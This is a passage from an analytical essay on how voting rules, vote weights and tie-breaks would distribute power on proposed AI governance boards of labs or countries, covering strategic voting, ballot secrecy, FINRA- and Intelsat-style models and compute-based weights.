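| Plurality | 0 | 24 | 24 | 36 |
| Runoff | 12 | 12 | 0 | 24 |
| Copeland | 8 | 8 | 8 | 24 |
| Borda | 36 | 30 | 12 | 72 |

Under plurality, A never has a reason to misreport its ranking. Its favourite wins unless B and C agree, and when they agree A can't stop them. B and C can gain by misreporting only when all three labs have different favourites, which happens in 48 profiles. In half of these, B ranks A's favourite last and gains by voting for C's favourite. C likewise gains by voting for B's favourite in the half where C ranks A's favourite last.

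Under the runoff, C never gains from lying, because it already chooses between the other two labs' favourites. The lab whose favourite loses the second vote can sometimes do better by backing C's favourite from the start.

Under the Borda count, some lab can gain by misreporting its ranking on a third of all profiles, and most of these opportunities go to the two larger labs. The usual method is *burying*, which means ranking the strongest rival last so that it gets fewer points. Borda apparently knew about the problem, since he said his method was "intended for only honest men".

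These counts are much smaller than one might expect from the influence scores, because those scores include changes that a lab would regret. A can change the Borda winner on all 216 profiles, but it can get a winner it prefers on only 36. Kurz and colleagues note that the same power analysis could cover strategic voters, but one would first have to work out how everyone votes in equilibrium, which is usually very difficult.

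### How the 52 percent lab can fight back

Burying can help the majority lab that lost under Borda when everyone was honest. That lab has 52 percent of the votes and ranks release first, limited release second and holding back third. The others all rank limited release first, holding back second and release third. The table shows the results, per 100 votes, when one side or both misreport.

| Large lab's ballot | Other labs' ballot | Release | Limited release | Hold back |
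|---|---|---|---|---|
| honest | honest | 104 | **148** | 48 |
| buries limited release | honest | **104** | 96 | 100 |
| buries limited release | puts holding back first | 104 | 48 | **148** |
| honest | puts holding back first | **104** | 100 | 96 |

If the large lab moves limited release to last place, release wins with 104 points, against 100 for holding back and 96 for limited release. If the other labs expect this, they can rank holding back first and limited release second, and holding back then wins with 148 points. Holding back is the large lab's true last choice, and every member of the board prefers limited release to it.

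No outcome here is stable, because in every row one side would do better by changing its ballot. The large lab can always get release if it sees the other ballots before voting, and the other labs can always stop release if they see the large lab's ballot before voting.

If the ballots are simultaneous, each side has to vote unpredictably. Suppose each side values its second choice half as much as its first, and its last choice at nothing. In equilibrium, the large lab falsely ranks limited release last two times in three, and the others vote honestly two times in three. Release then wins five times in nine, and limited release and holding back each win two times in nine. The large lab does somewhat better than under honest voting, and the others do much worse.

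### When a lab can divide its votes

A lab could protect itself more reliably if it could split its votes across different ballots. It could then rank its favourite first on every ballot and divide the lower places evenly among the rivals, so that none of them gets much help.

Suppose the lab has a share s of the votes and there are m options. Its favourite gets s(m − 1) points from its own ballots. The lower places are worth m − 2, m − 3 and so on down to 0, which average (m − 2)/2, so each rival gets s(m − 2)/2. At worst, all the other labs rank the same rival first, which adds (1 − s)(m − 1). The lab's favourite therefore wins for certain if

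s(m − 1) > s(m − 2)/2 + (1 − s)(m − 1), which simplifies to s > 2(m − 1)/(3m − 2)

If a lab can split its votes among different rankings, the threshold is 4/7 (about 57 percent) with three options, 60 percent with four and 64 percent with ten, and it never reaches two thirds. The corresponding thresholds for a lab that must submit one ranking are 67, 75 and 90 percent. A charter that uses Borda should therefore require one ballot from each lab, or it will lose much of the protection against a majority holder.

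The lab with 52 percent of the votes has less than 4/7 (about 57 percent), so dividing its votes would not guarantee release. B and C together hold 8 of the 14 votes, exactly 4/7. Even if they divided those votes perfectly, they could only force a tie at 16 points, and B's 5 votes and C's 3 don't divide evenly.

*Why Instant-Runoff Voting Is So Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation* (Durand, 2025) gives an example in which a group of voters can't elect its candidate because ballots can't be split. The rule gives 7 points for first place, 6 for second and 0 for any other place. Eight voters choose among candidates 1, 2 and 3. Three of them rank candidate 1 first and candidate 3 second, and the other five want candidate 2 to win. Those five must rank candidate 2 first and divide their second places between candidates 1 and 3 so that neither catches up. To do that, they would have to give candidate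 1 between 2.17 and 2.33 of the five second places, and no whole number falls in that range.

Conitzer and Walsh show that dividing unequal weights in this way is NP-complete, which means no known method always solves it quickly. They also report that real cases are often easy to solve. On a board of three labs, a coalition of two has only 36 pairs of ballots to check, so computational difficulty does not protect the board.

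### Evidence from larger electorates

Most research on manipulation concerns many equal voters. In *Which Voting Rules Are More Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation?*, Durand (2026) studies how often some group of voters could work together to get a result they all prefer. In his model, a share θ of the voters have the same ranking and the rest choose rankings at random. Each rule has a critical value of θ. In a very large electorate, some group can almost always manipulate the result if θ is below that value and almost never if θ is above it.

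For plurality with three options, the critical value of θ is 1/7. The leading option gets θ + (1 − θ)/3 of the votes, and (1 − θ)/2 of the voters prefer a given rival to it. Those voters can elect the rival by uniting behind it if their share is larger than the leading option's, which is the case when θ is below 1/7. A lower critical value is safer because this strategy then works for a smaller range of θ.

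| Rule | Three options | Five options |
|---|---|---|
| Runoff | 0 | 1/11 |
| Plurality | 1/7 | 3/13 |
| Copeland | 0 to 1/4, depending on the tie-break | 1/4 |
| Borda | 1/4 | 1/2 |

Durand tested the model on more than 11,000 profiles built from Netflix film ratings and more than 10,000 built from political elections. With five options, it predicted the order of most rules well in both, even though manipulation was possible much more often in the Netflix data. With three options, Copeland does best if the charter settles cycles by instant runoff and worst if it settles them by Borda. On the three-lab board, though, a runoff tie-break doesn't help, since some lab can still gain on 24 profiles, as many as with a fixed order.

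Favardin, Lepelley and Serais (2002), in *Borda rule, Copeland method and strategic manipulation*, likewise found Borda significantly more vulnerable to manipulation than Copeland. A more general argument also favors rules like Copeland, which elect the Condorcet winner whenever there is one. Durand, Mathieu and Noirie report that, for a large class of rules, changing a rule to do this never makes it more open to manipulation by groups and usually makes it less open.

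A lab can't always be sure how its rivals will vote. Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit (2024), in *Learning to Manipulate Under Limited Information*, trained over 100,000 small neural networks to cast one tactical ballot in committees of 5 to 21 equal voters. The networks learned to manipulate Borda very profitably even when they knew only which option would win each two-way contest. Instant runoff, which is the same as plurality runoff with three options, resisted them quite well, but a manipulator that knew every ballot could also exploit it profitably. Labs that negotiate before each vote are probably closer to knowing every ballot than to having the networks' limited information, so the runoff may resist manipulation less well on a small board.

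*Asymptotics of the minimum manipulating coalition size for positional voting rules* finds that, with three options and a large electorate, very small groups can manipulate Borda less often than they can manipulate plurality. But even lab C has a fifth of the votes, so it isn't a very small group, and the count for the three-lab board matches the studies that rank Borda last in resisting manipulation.

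### Adding a near-copy of an option

A lab that can add options to the ballot may not need to misreport its ranking. Suppose the board starts with two options, releasing a model or holding it back for six months. A and C prefer release and B prefers holding back, so release wins by 9 to 5. B then proposes a near-copy of its favourite, such as holding the model back for seven months. Every lab ranks the copy just below the original.

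| Lab | Votes | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | release | hold back | near-copy |
| B | 5 | hold back | near-copy | release |
| C | 3 | release | hold back | near-copy |

Under Borda, holding back now wins with 19 points (9 × 1 + 5 × 2), against 18 for release and 5 for the copy. No lab has changed its mind about release, and none wants the copy. The result changes because B ranks the copy between holding back and release. B's preference for holding back over release therefore counts for 2 points per vote, while A's and C's opposite preference still counts for 1.

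In response, A and C can rank holding back last, which leaves it with 10 points and lets release win with 18. Or they can add a near-copy of release, just below the original on every ballot, so that release wins by 32 points to 24. B could then add another copy of its own. This contest doesn't arise under the other three rules, because release has a majority of first places.

Under plurality, a near-copy takes votes from the option it resembles. Suppose instead that B and C prefer holding back to release, so holding back beats release by 8 to 6. This time A proposes the seven-month version. If B prefers six months and C prefers seven, their votes split 5 to 3 and release wins with 6. A lab under plurality therefore wants near-copies of its rivals' options on the ballot, rather than near-copies of its own as under Borda.

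A runoff would prevent this, because C's option would drop out and C would then back B's version over release. One of the two versions of holding back would also win under Copeland and Borda.

A's influence under plurality rises with the number of options. As this example shows, A could use that by finding a detail on which B and C disagree, without having to persuade anyone.

### A series of yes-or-no motions

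The board could try to avoid these problems by voting on two options at a time, as many committees do with amendments. Each vote is then a simple majority decision in which a false ballot can't help a lab win that vote. But the order of the votes can decide the final result. Consider the profile that produced a cycle earlier:

| Lab | Votes | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
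| A | 6 | release | limited release | hold back |
| B | 5 | limited release | hold back | release |
| C | 3 | hold back | release | limited release |

Release beats limited release, limited release beats holding back, and holding back beats release. If the board votes on two of these and then puts the winner against the third, the third wins as long as the labs vote honestly. A chair with no votes could therefore get any of the three results by choosing which option enters last.

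Labs that know the order of the votes can look ahead. Suppose the first vote is between release and limited release, and the winner then faces holding back. If release wins the first vote, it will lose to holding back, which A ranks last. A should therefore vote for limited release, even though it prefers release. Limited release then wins the first vote by 11 to 3 and beats holding back in the second.

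| First vote | Enters last | Winner if labs vote honestly | Winner if labs look ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| release or limited release | hold back | hold back | limited release |
| limited release or hold back | release | release | hold back |
| hold back or release | limited release | limited release | release |

When members vote tactically, the chair can still get any result, but the option that its favourite would beat has to come last. A chair who expects honest votes may therefore choose the wrong order.

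Under impartial culture, only 1 profile in 18 on this board has a cycle. In the others, honest voting selects the Condorcet winner whatever order the options are voted on, because that option wins every vote it enters.

### Who benefits from the tie-break

Copeland's rule puts all three options to the vote at once, so no lab can gain control by setting the order of votes. But if the majority preferences form a cycle, each option wins one pairwise contest and the tie-break decides the winner.

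An obvious rule for ties is to keep the status quo. If the model is still inside the lab, that means holding it back, even though A and B both prefer limited release. But if the model is already on sale when a new test suggests that it is dangerous, a tie leaves it on the market. A rule that the founders meant as a precaution then results in the riskiest option, even though B and C would rather withdraw the model.

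A better charter would break ties in favour of the option that is easiest to reverse. If the board holds a model back today, it can still release it next month, but it can't undo harm from a release or recover copies that outsiders have made. This rule favours caution, and the labs should adopt it openly if they want it. A higher quota for release would also favour caution, but it would affect many more decisions than the few with a cycle.

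If ties are broken in favour of holding back, a lab can also gain by creating a false cycle, as B did earlier. On the three-lab board, 12 profiles contain a real cycle, and on another 12 one lab could create a false cycle and benefit from the tie-break. The other labs can often respond. In B's case, A could rank limited release first instead of release, and limited release would then win with 9 of the 14 votes.

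Adding a near-copy of an option can also get around the tie-break. If the cycle in the previous section also includes a copy of limited release that everyone ranks just below the original, release beats both versions of limited release, and the original beats holding back and the copy. Release and the original limited release then have two wins each. Holding back has only one, so a clause that favoured it in a tie would no longer protect it.

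### Who should write the ballot?

No single lab should control the list of options or the order of votes. With that control, A could split its rivals' votes under plurality, and B could overturn a 9 to 5 majority under Borda. Giving the job to an outsider would remove the conflict of interest, but the outsider could still influence the result, as the example of the chair with no votes shows.

The board could reasonably let every lab add options, so that no lab could keep a serious alternative off the ballot, and decide among them all in one ranked vote, so that no lab could exploit the order of votes. An independent secretary could then check the ballots for near-copies. Voting theorists often treat options as copies if every member ranks them next to each other. The board would first treat the copies as one option and choose between them only if that option won.

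In both near-copy examples, this restores the original result. The test can also group options that are quite different. In the original release decision, every lab ranked limited release next to holding back, so the secretary would group them. The group would beat release by 8 to 6, and limited release would then beat holding back by 9 to 5. Limited release is the Condorcet winner, so the grouping does no harm there. A lab could still try to avoid the test by ranking something between the copies, but doing so can give it a worse result. If B had put release between the two versions of holding back, release would have won under Borda by 23 points to 19.

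On a board of three labs, runoff and Copeland need less oversight than plurality or Borda, which is a good reason to prefer them if the labs don't trust anyone as secretary.

### Should ballots be secret?

Ballots should be secret at least until every lab has voted. In the 52 percent example, the side that votes second can exploit what it knows about the other's ballot. Secrecy removes that advantage, though labs can still guess each other's votes.

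Keeping the ballots secret after the vote is much harder when members have different weights. If A, B and C have 6, 5 and 3 votes, every combination of labs has a different total, so publishing the plurality totals reveals every vote. For example, only B and C together could have given an option 8 votes. Borda totals are sometimes ambiguous, because moving an option up one place on A's ballot adds 6 points, the same as moving it up two places on C's.

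Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues (2025), in *B-Privacy*, tested whether vote totals reveal individual ballots, using 3,844 past votes in 31 blockchain groups that weight votes by tokens. The real ballots were public, so they could check their results. Using only the totals and each voter's weight, they recovered every ballot in 90.1 percent of the votes with 45 or fewer voters. The only obstacle in the rest of these votes was that some voters with identical weights had voted differently.

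Their main worry is bribery, since a briber needs to check that a voter has kept the bargain. On a board of labs, the bribe might be discounted chips or a commercial contract. Publishing only the winner would make checking harder, but it would also hide the margin of victory. Even then, a briber can promise to pay if a particular option wins. On a board of three, the winner alone can also reveal how the other labs voted. If A's option loses under plurality, A knows that both B and C voted for the winner.

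Permanent secrecy would therefore protect the labs very little from one another, and it would make it harder for the public to find out which of them voted to release a dangerous model. Sealing the ballots during the vote and publishing them afterwards seems better. Published ballots would also show how each lab ranked the options, though tactical voting would make those rankings less reliable evidence of the labs' real views. Conitzer and Walsh count this loss of information among the harms of manipulation, and it is serious if regulators use the ballots to learn what the labs think is safe.

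## Who would control the AI boards now proposed?

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a joint body and may soon have to write its charter. They tentatively call it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and hope to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Its reported tasks are to set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and to certify outside auditors (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*).

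When the plan became public in September, the three labs had not set out the board's enforcement powers. As of early December 2026, they also appear not to have published its seats, weights or voting rule, so outsiders cannot calculate how much influence each lab would have. If each lab had one vote, any two could outvote the third.

It's also unclear who else would join. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI signed a voluntary commitment at the White House in September (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). President Trump said they would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). But signing that commitment is different from joining a standards body, and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg had reportedly advised Trump against the idea of one (Gold,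 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*).

### The model is a board with seats

The labs based their plan on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American brokerage firms. FINRA's board uses seats rather than weighted votes. It has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry, according to *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026). A public governor can't have a material business relationship with a member firm.

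FINRA also has powers that a voluntary club of labs would lack. According to Lawfare, every brokerage firm must join, and members' fees fund its $1.3 billion budget. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, supervises FINRA and requires a majority of its board to be independent of the industry. The labs first wanted federal oversight too, but Stan reports that a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration.

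Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, whose July proposal started the labs' discussions, wanted a board that had a majority of independent members and included winners of the Turing Award, a computing prize. Labs would at first submit models for testing voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, and later would have to pass the tests before selling a model in the United States, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

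Thomas would use compute to decide membership but not to weight votes. Any American developer with a model trained using at least 10²⁶ operations would be a member. The members would jointly elect the industry's governors, and independent governors would outnumber the industry's by two or three.

An election like this raises the choice of voting rule again, because there will often be more than two candidates. If three labs filled ten industry seats one at a time by majority vote, any two of them could choose all ten governors. Thomas prefers electing governors to giving each firm a seat, because elected governors make it harder for a single firm to push through rules that favour it. That may be right, but the charter would need a proportional method or a limit on seats to stop two firms from doing so together.

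### Would independent members hold the balance?

An independent majority controls the board if its members vote together. If they don't, a united industry can still win most votes.

Suppose a board has FINRA's 12 public and 10 industry governors, each with one vote, and needs 12 votes to pass a proposal. If the industry governors vote as a bloc and each public governor votes yes or no at random, the bloc decides the result unless none, one or all 12 of the public governors vote yes. Those exceptions make up 14 of the 4,096 possible patterns of public votes, so the bloc decides the result 99.7 percent of the time.

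Assuming that public governors vote at random overstates the industry's power, because they presumably share some commitment to the public interest. But even if each public governor has only a one-in-five chance of supporting an industry proposal, the industry gets the two extra votes it needs 73 percent of the time, provided the governors decide independently.

The same problem can arise if independent members have a weighted vote. The next table adds an independent member to the three-lab board and shows each member's Penrose-Banzhaf score on a yes-or-no vote that needs a simple majority.

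| Independent member's votes | Votes needed | A (6) | B (5) | C (3) | Independent member |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 8 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | |
| 3 | 9 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 5 | 10 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 9 | 12 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| 15 | 15 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Adding an independent member with 3 votes raises the score of A, the largest lab, from 1/2 to 3/4. B and C can no longer pass a proposal together, because their 8 votes are now one short, while A can pass one with any one of the other three members. If the independent member has 5 votes, C becomes a null player. The independent member needs 9 votes, nearly two fifths of the new total, to replace A as the member that can pass a proposal with any one other member.

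A few outside seats can help the lab they are supposed to restrain. Founders who want public control should give the independent members a majority and a way to coordinate, such as their own staff and a meeting before each vote.

Thomas would require a candidate for an independent seat to win a majority among the industry governors and another among the sitting independent governors. This should produce people whom both sides respect, but any five of the ten industry governors could block a candidate. The Council on Foreign Relations describes a related concern about "composition drift" at FINRA, where public members' conflicts of interest can shift over time and move the board away from public priorities. An industry veto over appointments could make that drift worse. Letting a supervisor fill seats after a deadlock would reduce the danger but give politicians more say.

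### The case against labs regulating themselves

The main objection to self-regulation is that the labs would write rules for their own products and pay the people who check them. The Council on Foreign Relations compares this to the credit-rating agencies, which took fees from the companies whose debt they rated and lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. Another objection concerns competitors excluded from writing the rules. The Straits Times reported that the head of Cohere, a Canadian AI company, has accused the leading American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Thomas's plan wouldn't satisfy him, since foreign firms would have to follow the rules without votes or seats.

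Defenders answer some of this criticism by pointing out that labs know more than officials do about how their models fail and can write rules faster. The Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) acknowledges the complaint that self-regulators are opaque private bodies using powers that belong to government, but argues that AI moves too quickly for ordinary federal rulemaking. Thomas adds that labs want their rivals to face scrutiny, so some member will usually favour enforcing any particular rule. This is also a reason to doubt that the industry governors would always vote as a bloc.

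Thomas would fund the regulator with a charge on companies that supply compute, to reduce the labs' control over its funding. A government supervisor could also impose a rule if the labs failed to write an adequate one.

These replies work best for a body with a supervisor and compulsory membership. The Standards Authority, as reported, has no government oversight. If membership were also voluntary, a lab could leave after losing an important vote. Every influence score in the earlier sections assumes that the decision binds the losers. On a board that can't bind them, the lab that would lose least by leaving may have more bargaining power than its votes alone would give it, because the others have to keep it satisfied enough to stay.

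Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, prefers a federal agency that could block a release from its first day, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Such an agency would avoid the board's conflict of interest, but it would need to hire people who understand the models. Thomas uses roughly $1 million a year as a benchmark for what high-quality AI engineers earn, and he doubts that Congress would let a government agency pay that much.

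### Competitors who vote on each other's products

A board of labs also has an antitrust problem, because a vote for safety can look like an agreement not to compete. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company, by then called SpaceXAI. The subscribers allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower AI development, according to the Associated Press report *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work needn't wait for one.

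The suit concerns public statements, but a board could block a model's release. If A has trained a new model and B and C vote to hold it back, they may believe it is dangerous, but they also keep a competitor's product off the market. Their rankings would be the same whether their motive was safety or competition. An influence score can show that B and C had the power to stop the release, but not why they used it.

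This gives the labs a reason to vote only on general standards and leave the decision on each model to staff or independent members. It would also make some labs reluctant to publish their ballots, since a plaintiff could use them as evidence. Thomas thinks Congress should create an antitrust exception for safety coordination. He suggests that until then, the president could use the Defense Production Act to sponsor a voluntary agreement among the labs, exempt from antitrust liability.

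### A project with 52 percent for one country

Forethought has proposed an international project to build AI, with detailed voting arrangements that base each country's votes on its investment. The nine suggested founders are the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany.

| Holder | Share of equity | Votes? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | yes |
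| The other eight founders, together | 15% | yes |
| Reserved for all countries in good standing | 10% | unclear |
| For sale to other members | 23% | only if a country buys it |

Forethought would let a simple majority of votes settle most decisions. The United States could therefore pass or block any of these decisions alone, and the other countries would all be null players, meaning their votes could never change the result. Forethought accepts this because it thinks the United States wouldn't otherwise join.

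Major decisions, which include deploying a model and releasing its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders, or six of the nine. The United States could block any major decision, because everyone else together would have at most 48 percent of the votes. Any four founders could also block one.

The United States' power to *pass* a major decision depends on whether the decision needs two thirds of all the equity or two thirds of the equity that carries votes. These differ because companies and individuals can buy equity but can't vote with it. The proposal leaves open which rule applies.

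Under the second reading, if companies buy the whole 23 percent that is for sale, only 77 percent of the equity carries votes. The United States then has 52/77 of the votes, or 67.5 percent, and meets the two-thirds requirement by itself. It does so whenever at least 22 percent of the equity has no vote. The reserved 10 percent may have none, because the draft treaty lists influence over decisions as a benefit for members but not for other countries in good standing. If it has none and companies buy everything that is for sale, the United States has 52/67 of the votes, or 77.6 percent.

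On the first reading, only the founders' equity carries votes, so there are 67 votes and a proposal needs 66.7 of them. Any founder with more than a third of a percentage point could then block it, which gives almost every founder a veto. The other reasonable reading of the same clause gives one country two thirds of the votes.

The founder requirement would limit the United States' power even if it had two thirds of the votes by itself, because it would still need the support of five of the other eight founders. If every pattern of yes and no votes is equally likely, its Penrose-Banzhaf score is 93/256, or 0.36, and each of the other founders scores 35/256, or 0.14. Without the founder requirement, these scores would be 1 and 0.

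Forethought's summary and main proposal both include that requirement, but its draft treaty, presumably by mistake, omits it and requires only a two-thirds "vote share". Under the draft, the United States could control major decisions alone, including treaty amendments, if enough equity went to companies. Negotiators should add the requirement to the treaty and specify which votes count.

Some of the proposed safeguards don't depend on votes. Leaders from every founding country would have access to kill switches in the data centres. Each founder would also hold part of the encrypted model, if that proves technically possible, and two thirds of the founders would have to agree to decrypt it. If one founder could use a kill switch alone, it could stop the project, and no voting index measures that power.

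### What Borda would change

Borda would give the other countries some influence over ordinary decisions with three or more options, because 52 percent of the votes is below its two-thirds threshold for a dictator with three options. If all the other voting countries submitted a single ranking, and it was independent of the American one, their bloc would have an influence of 0.417, the same as lab A has against the alliance of B and C.

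Non-voting equity could also remove this protection. With 67.5 percent of the votes, the United States would be a dictator under Borda with three options, but not with four. With 77.6 percent, it would also be a dictator with four options, but not with five.

Major decisions would also still need the double majority under Borda. The board could use Borda to choose one proposal from several, then vote on whether to adopt it, which would take two thirds of the votes and the support of six founders. The United States would keep its veto in that second vote, so the other countries could gain more say over which proposal comes forward but couldn't adopt it without the United States.

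The United States might well refuse to use Borda even for ordinary decisions. Forethought's proposal offers it control over those decisions as a reason to join, and Borda would take some of that control away.

### Intelsat asked for allied votes separately

Forethought based its proposal on Intelsat, the organisation that the United States and its allies founded in 1964 to run a global satellite communications system. Members' votes depended on their use of the system, which the founders first estimated from international telephone traffic. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States began with 60.1 percent of the votes and was guaranteed at least 50.5 percent.

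Fourteen kinds of important decision needed the American votes plus another 12.5 percent. Canada, Australia and Japan together had only 8.5 percent, so at least one European country had to agree. For some of these decisions, including budgets and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5 percent if the members hadn't agreed after 60 days. The Europeans could then no longer block the decision if Canada, Australia and Japan all supported the United States.

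The agreement's rule was better than a plain two-thirds quota because it required votes in addition to the American ones, so the United States would still need allies however large its share became. Forethought's founder requirement has the same effect, which is why its absence from the draft treaty matters.

In practice, Intelsat's members made most decisions unanimously. As with the IMF's consensus elections, this doesn't show whether the voting rules mattered.

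The American advantage didn't last, because the first agreements were temporary and the permanent ones, which took effect in 1973, capped the United States at 40 percent of the votes however much it used the satellites. Forethought's draft treaty would also be temporary. Its members would have to make permanent arrangements within five years of developing AGI, as the treaty defines it, or by 2045, whichever came first. But an AI project could make its most important decisions before then, so a promise to share power later would matter less than it did for satellites.

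### Shares with a thousand votes

Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, would have one or more corporations develop advanced AI, rather than a treaty organisation. People and governments around the world could buy shares in these corporations, which the host government would regulate. Bostrom argues that existing property law may be more reliable than a new scheme for AI, and that rivals who own part of a project have less reason to attack it.

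Some shares might carry more votes than others. Bostrom's illustrative numbers are 1 vote for each class A share, 10 for each class B share and 1,000 for each class C share. Anyone could buy class A shares, while class C shares might go to founders and other key parties.

With numbers like these, a very small stake is enough to control the company. If it has only class A and class C shares, the holders of class C have a majority of the votes once they own more than 1 in 1,001 of the shares, or about 0.1 percent. If they voted together, as a bloc they would be a dictator under plurality, runoff and Copeland. Bostrom also suggests a possible limit of 20 percent for any single country, but a limit on shares wouldn't prevent such a small stake from controlling the company, so the charter would have to limit votes.

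The share classes also weaken Bostrom's argument that the plan would distribute profits and influence less unequally than a project owned by the United States alone. He measures inequality with the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 for perfect equality to 1 when one person has everything. He estimates about 0.90 to 0.92 for global ownership of stocks and 0.96 for an American national project, assuming that all Americans share equally in the project and nobody else has any part. The comparison is reasonable for profits, but it works for influence only if influence is roughly proportional to shares, which is very unlikely in a company where some shares carry 1,000 votes. Bostrom does say that votes should ideally be widely distributed too.

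Shareholders also rarely decide whether to release a product. They elect directors, who oversee the managers, and the host government can forbid a release whatever the shareholders want. A full account of control in Bostrom's model would have to include the directors and managers as well as the government.

### Could a lab get a majority through compute?

A board that weights votes by compute would first have to decide whether to count the compute a lab owns or the compute it uses, and that choice could create a dictator. Google owns many of its data centres and chips, while OpenAI and Anthropic rent a large part of theirs, and Anthropic rents some from Google. Outsiders can only estimate these totals, and the estimates for owned and used compute can differ greatly for the same lab.

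Suppose three labs use 42, 34 and 24 percent of their combined compute, and the smallest rents 10 percentage points of its share from the largest. No lab has a majority if the charter counts the compute each lab uses. If it instead counts the compute each lab owns, the shares become 52, 34 and 14 percent, and the largest lab is a dictator under every rule except Borda.

Intelsat's founders faced a similar question. They counted domestic telephone calls of more than two thousand kilometres as well as international calls, which raised the American share because of traffic with Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico.

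Control also depends on which companies join. A lab has a majority if it has more compute than all the other members combined, which is much easier on a board of three than on a board of six. For example, a lab with 40 percent of the combined compute of six companies has no majority if all six join. If only two of the others join, and they have 35 percent between them, the lab has 40 of 75 votes and controls the board.

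The influence scores for labs A, B and C apply to any board of three labs where no lab has a majority and the shares differ, except under Borda, where the scores depend on the exact shares. These scores don't apply to a board of six, which would require a new calculation.

Compute also changes much faster than IMF quotas. Forethought expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade if current trends continue. If every lab's compute grew at the same rate, their shares would stay the same, but small differences in growth add up quickly. Suppose A and B double their compute every year, C triples its compute, and the board updates the votes continuously. C starts with 3 of the 14 votes, becomes the largest lab before the end of the second year, and gets a majority early in the fourth. Under Copeland, its influence would stay at 0.551 for more than three years and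 then jump to 1.

Fixing the weights in the charter would prevent this, but the weights would soon have little to do with compute, and the fastest-growing lab might leave. A better solution is to cap each lab's share at less than half of the votes, so that none can become a dictator under any of the four rules. Intelsat's later limit of 40 percent had this effect.

Someone independent would have to verify the numbers, because each lab would gain from overstating its own. The auditors that the Standards Authority plans to certify might do this, but they shouldn't depend on a single lab for their fees. Thomas's charge on suppliers of compute could help, since the regulator would need records of what each supplier sold and could compare them with the labs' claims. Labs that own their chips would still need inspections.

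### Who chooses the rule?

A group needs some way to choose its first voting rule, and whoever has the advantage at that point can influence all later decisions. For example, Labs A and B could outvote C to adopt Borda, and a member with 52 percent of the votes could impose any rule it liked.

Founders usually need unanimity, since anyone can refuse to sign. Their vetoes aren't equally strong, because a founder that can manage without the agreement can hold out for longer. In the Intelsat negotiations, European countries considered threatening to build a rival system but realised that they didn't have the technology. They then negotiated as a bloc to get better terms. The United States had kept the United Nations and developing countries out of the negotiations, partly because it expected them to want one vote per country. That partly settled the voting rule in advance.

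Smaller labs could negotiate as a bloc too, and they would do best to start before anyone drafts the charter. Thomas warns that established companies have an interest in choosing membership criteria that suit themselves, and he would have the government supervisor set the criteria instead. Congress could similarly set the voting rule by law rather than leave it to the companies. The strongest labs could still lobby Congress, but their compute wouldn't give them votes on the rule.

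The amendment clause needs as much attention as the voting rule. A large founder could accept Borda or an independent majority to get the others to sign, and then vote to remove it. To protect the smaller members, the charter could require that any change to the voting rule or the amendment clause be approved by the same founders who must agree to decisions under that rule.
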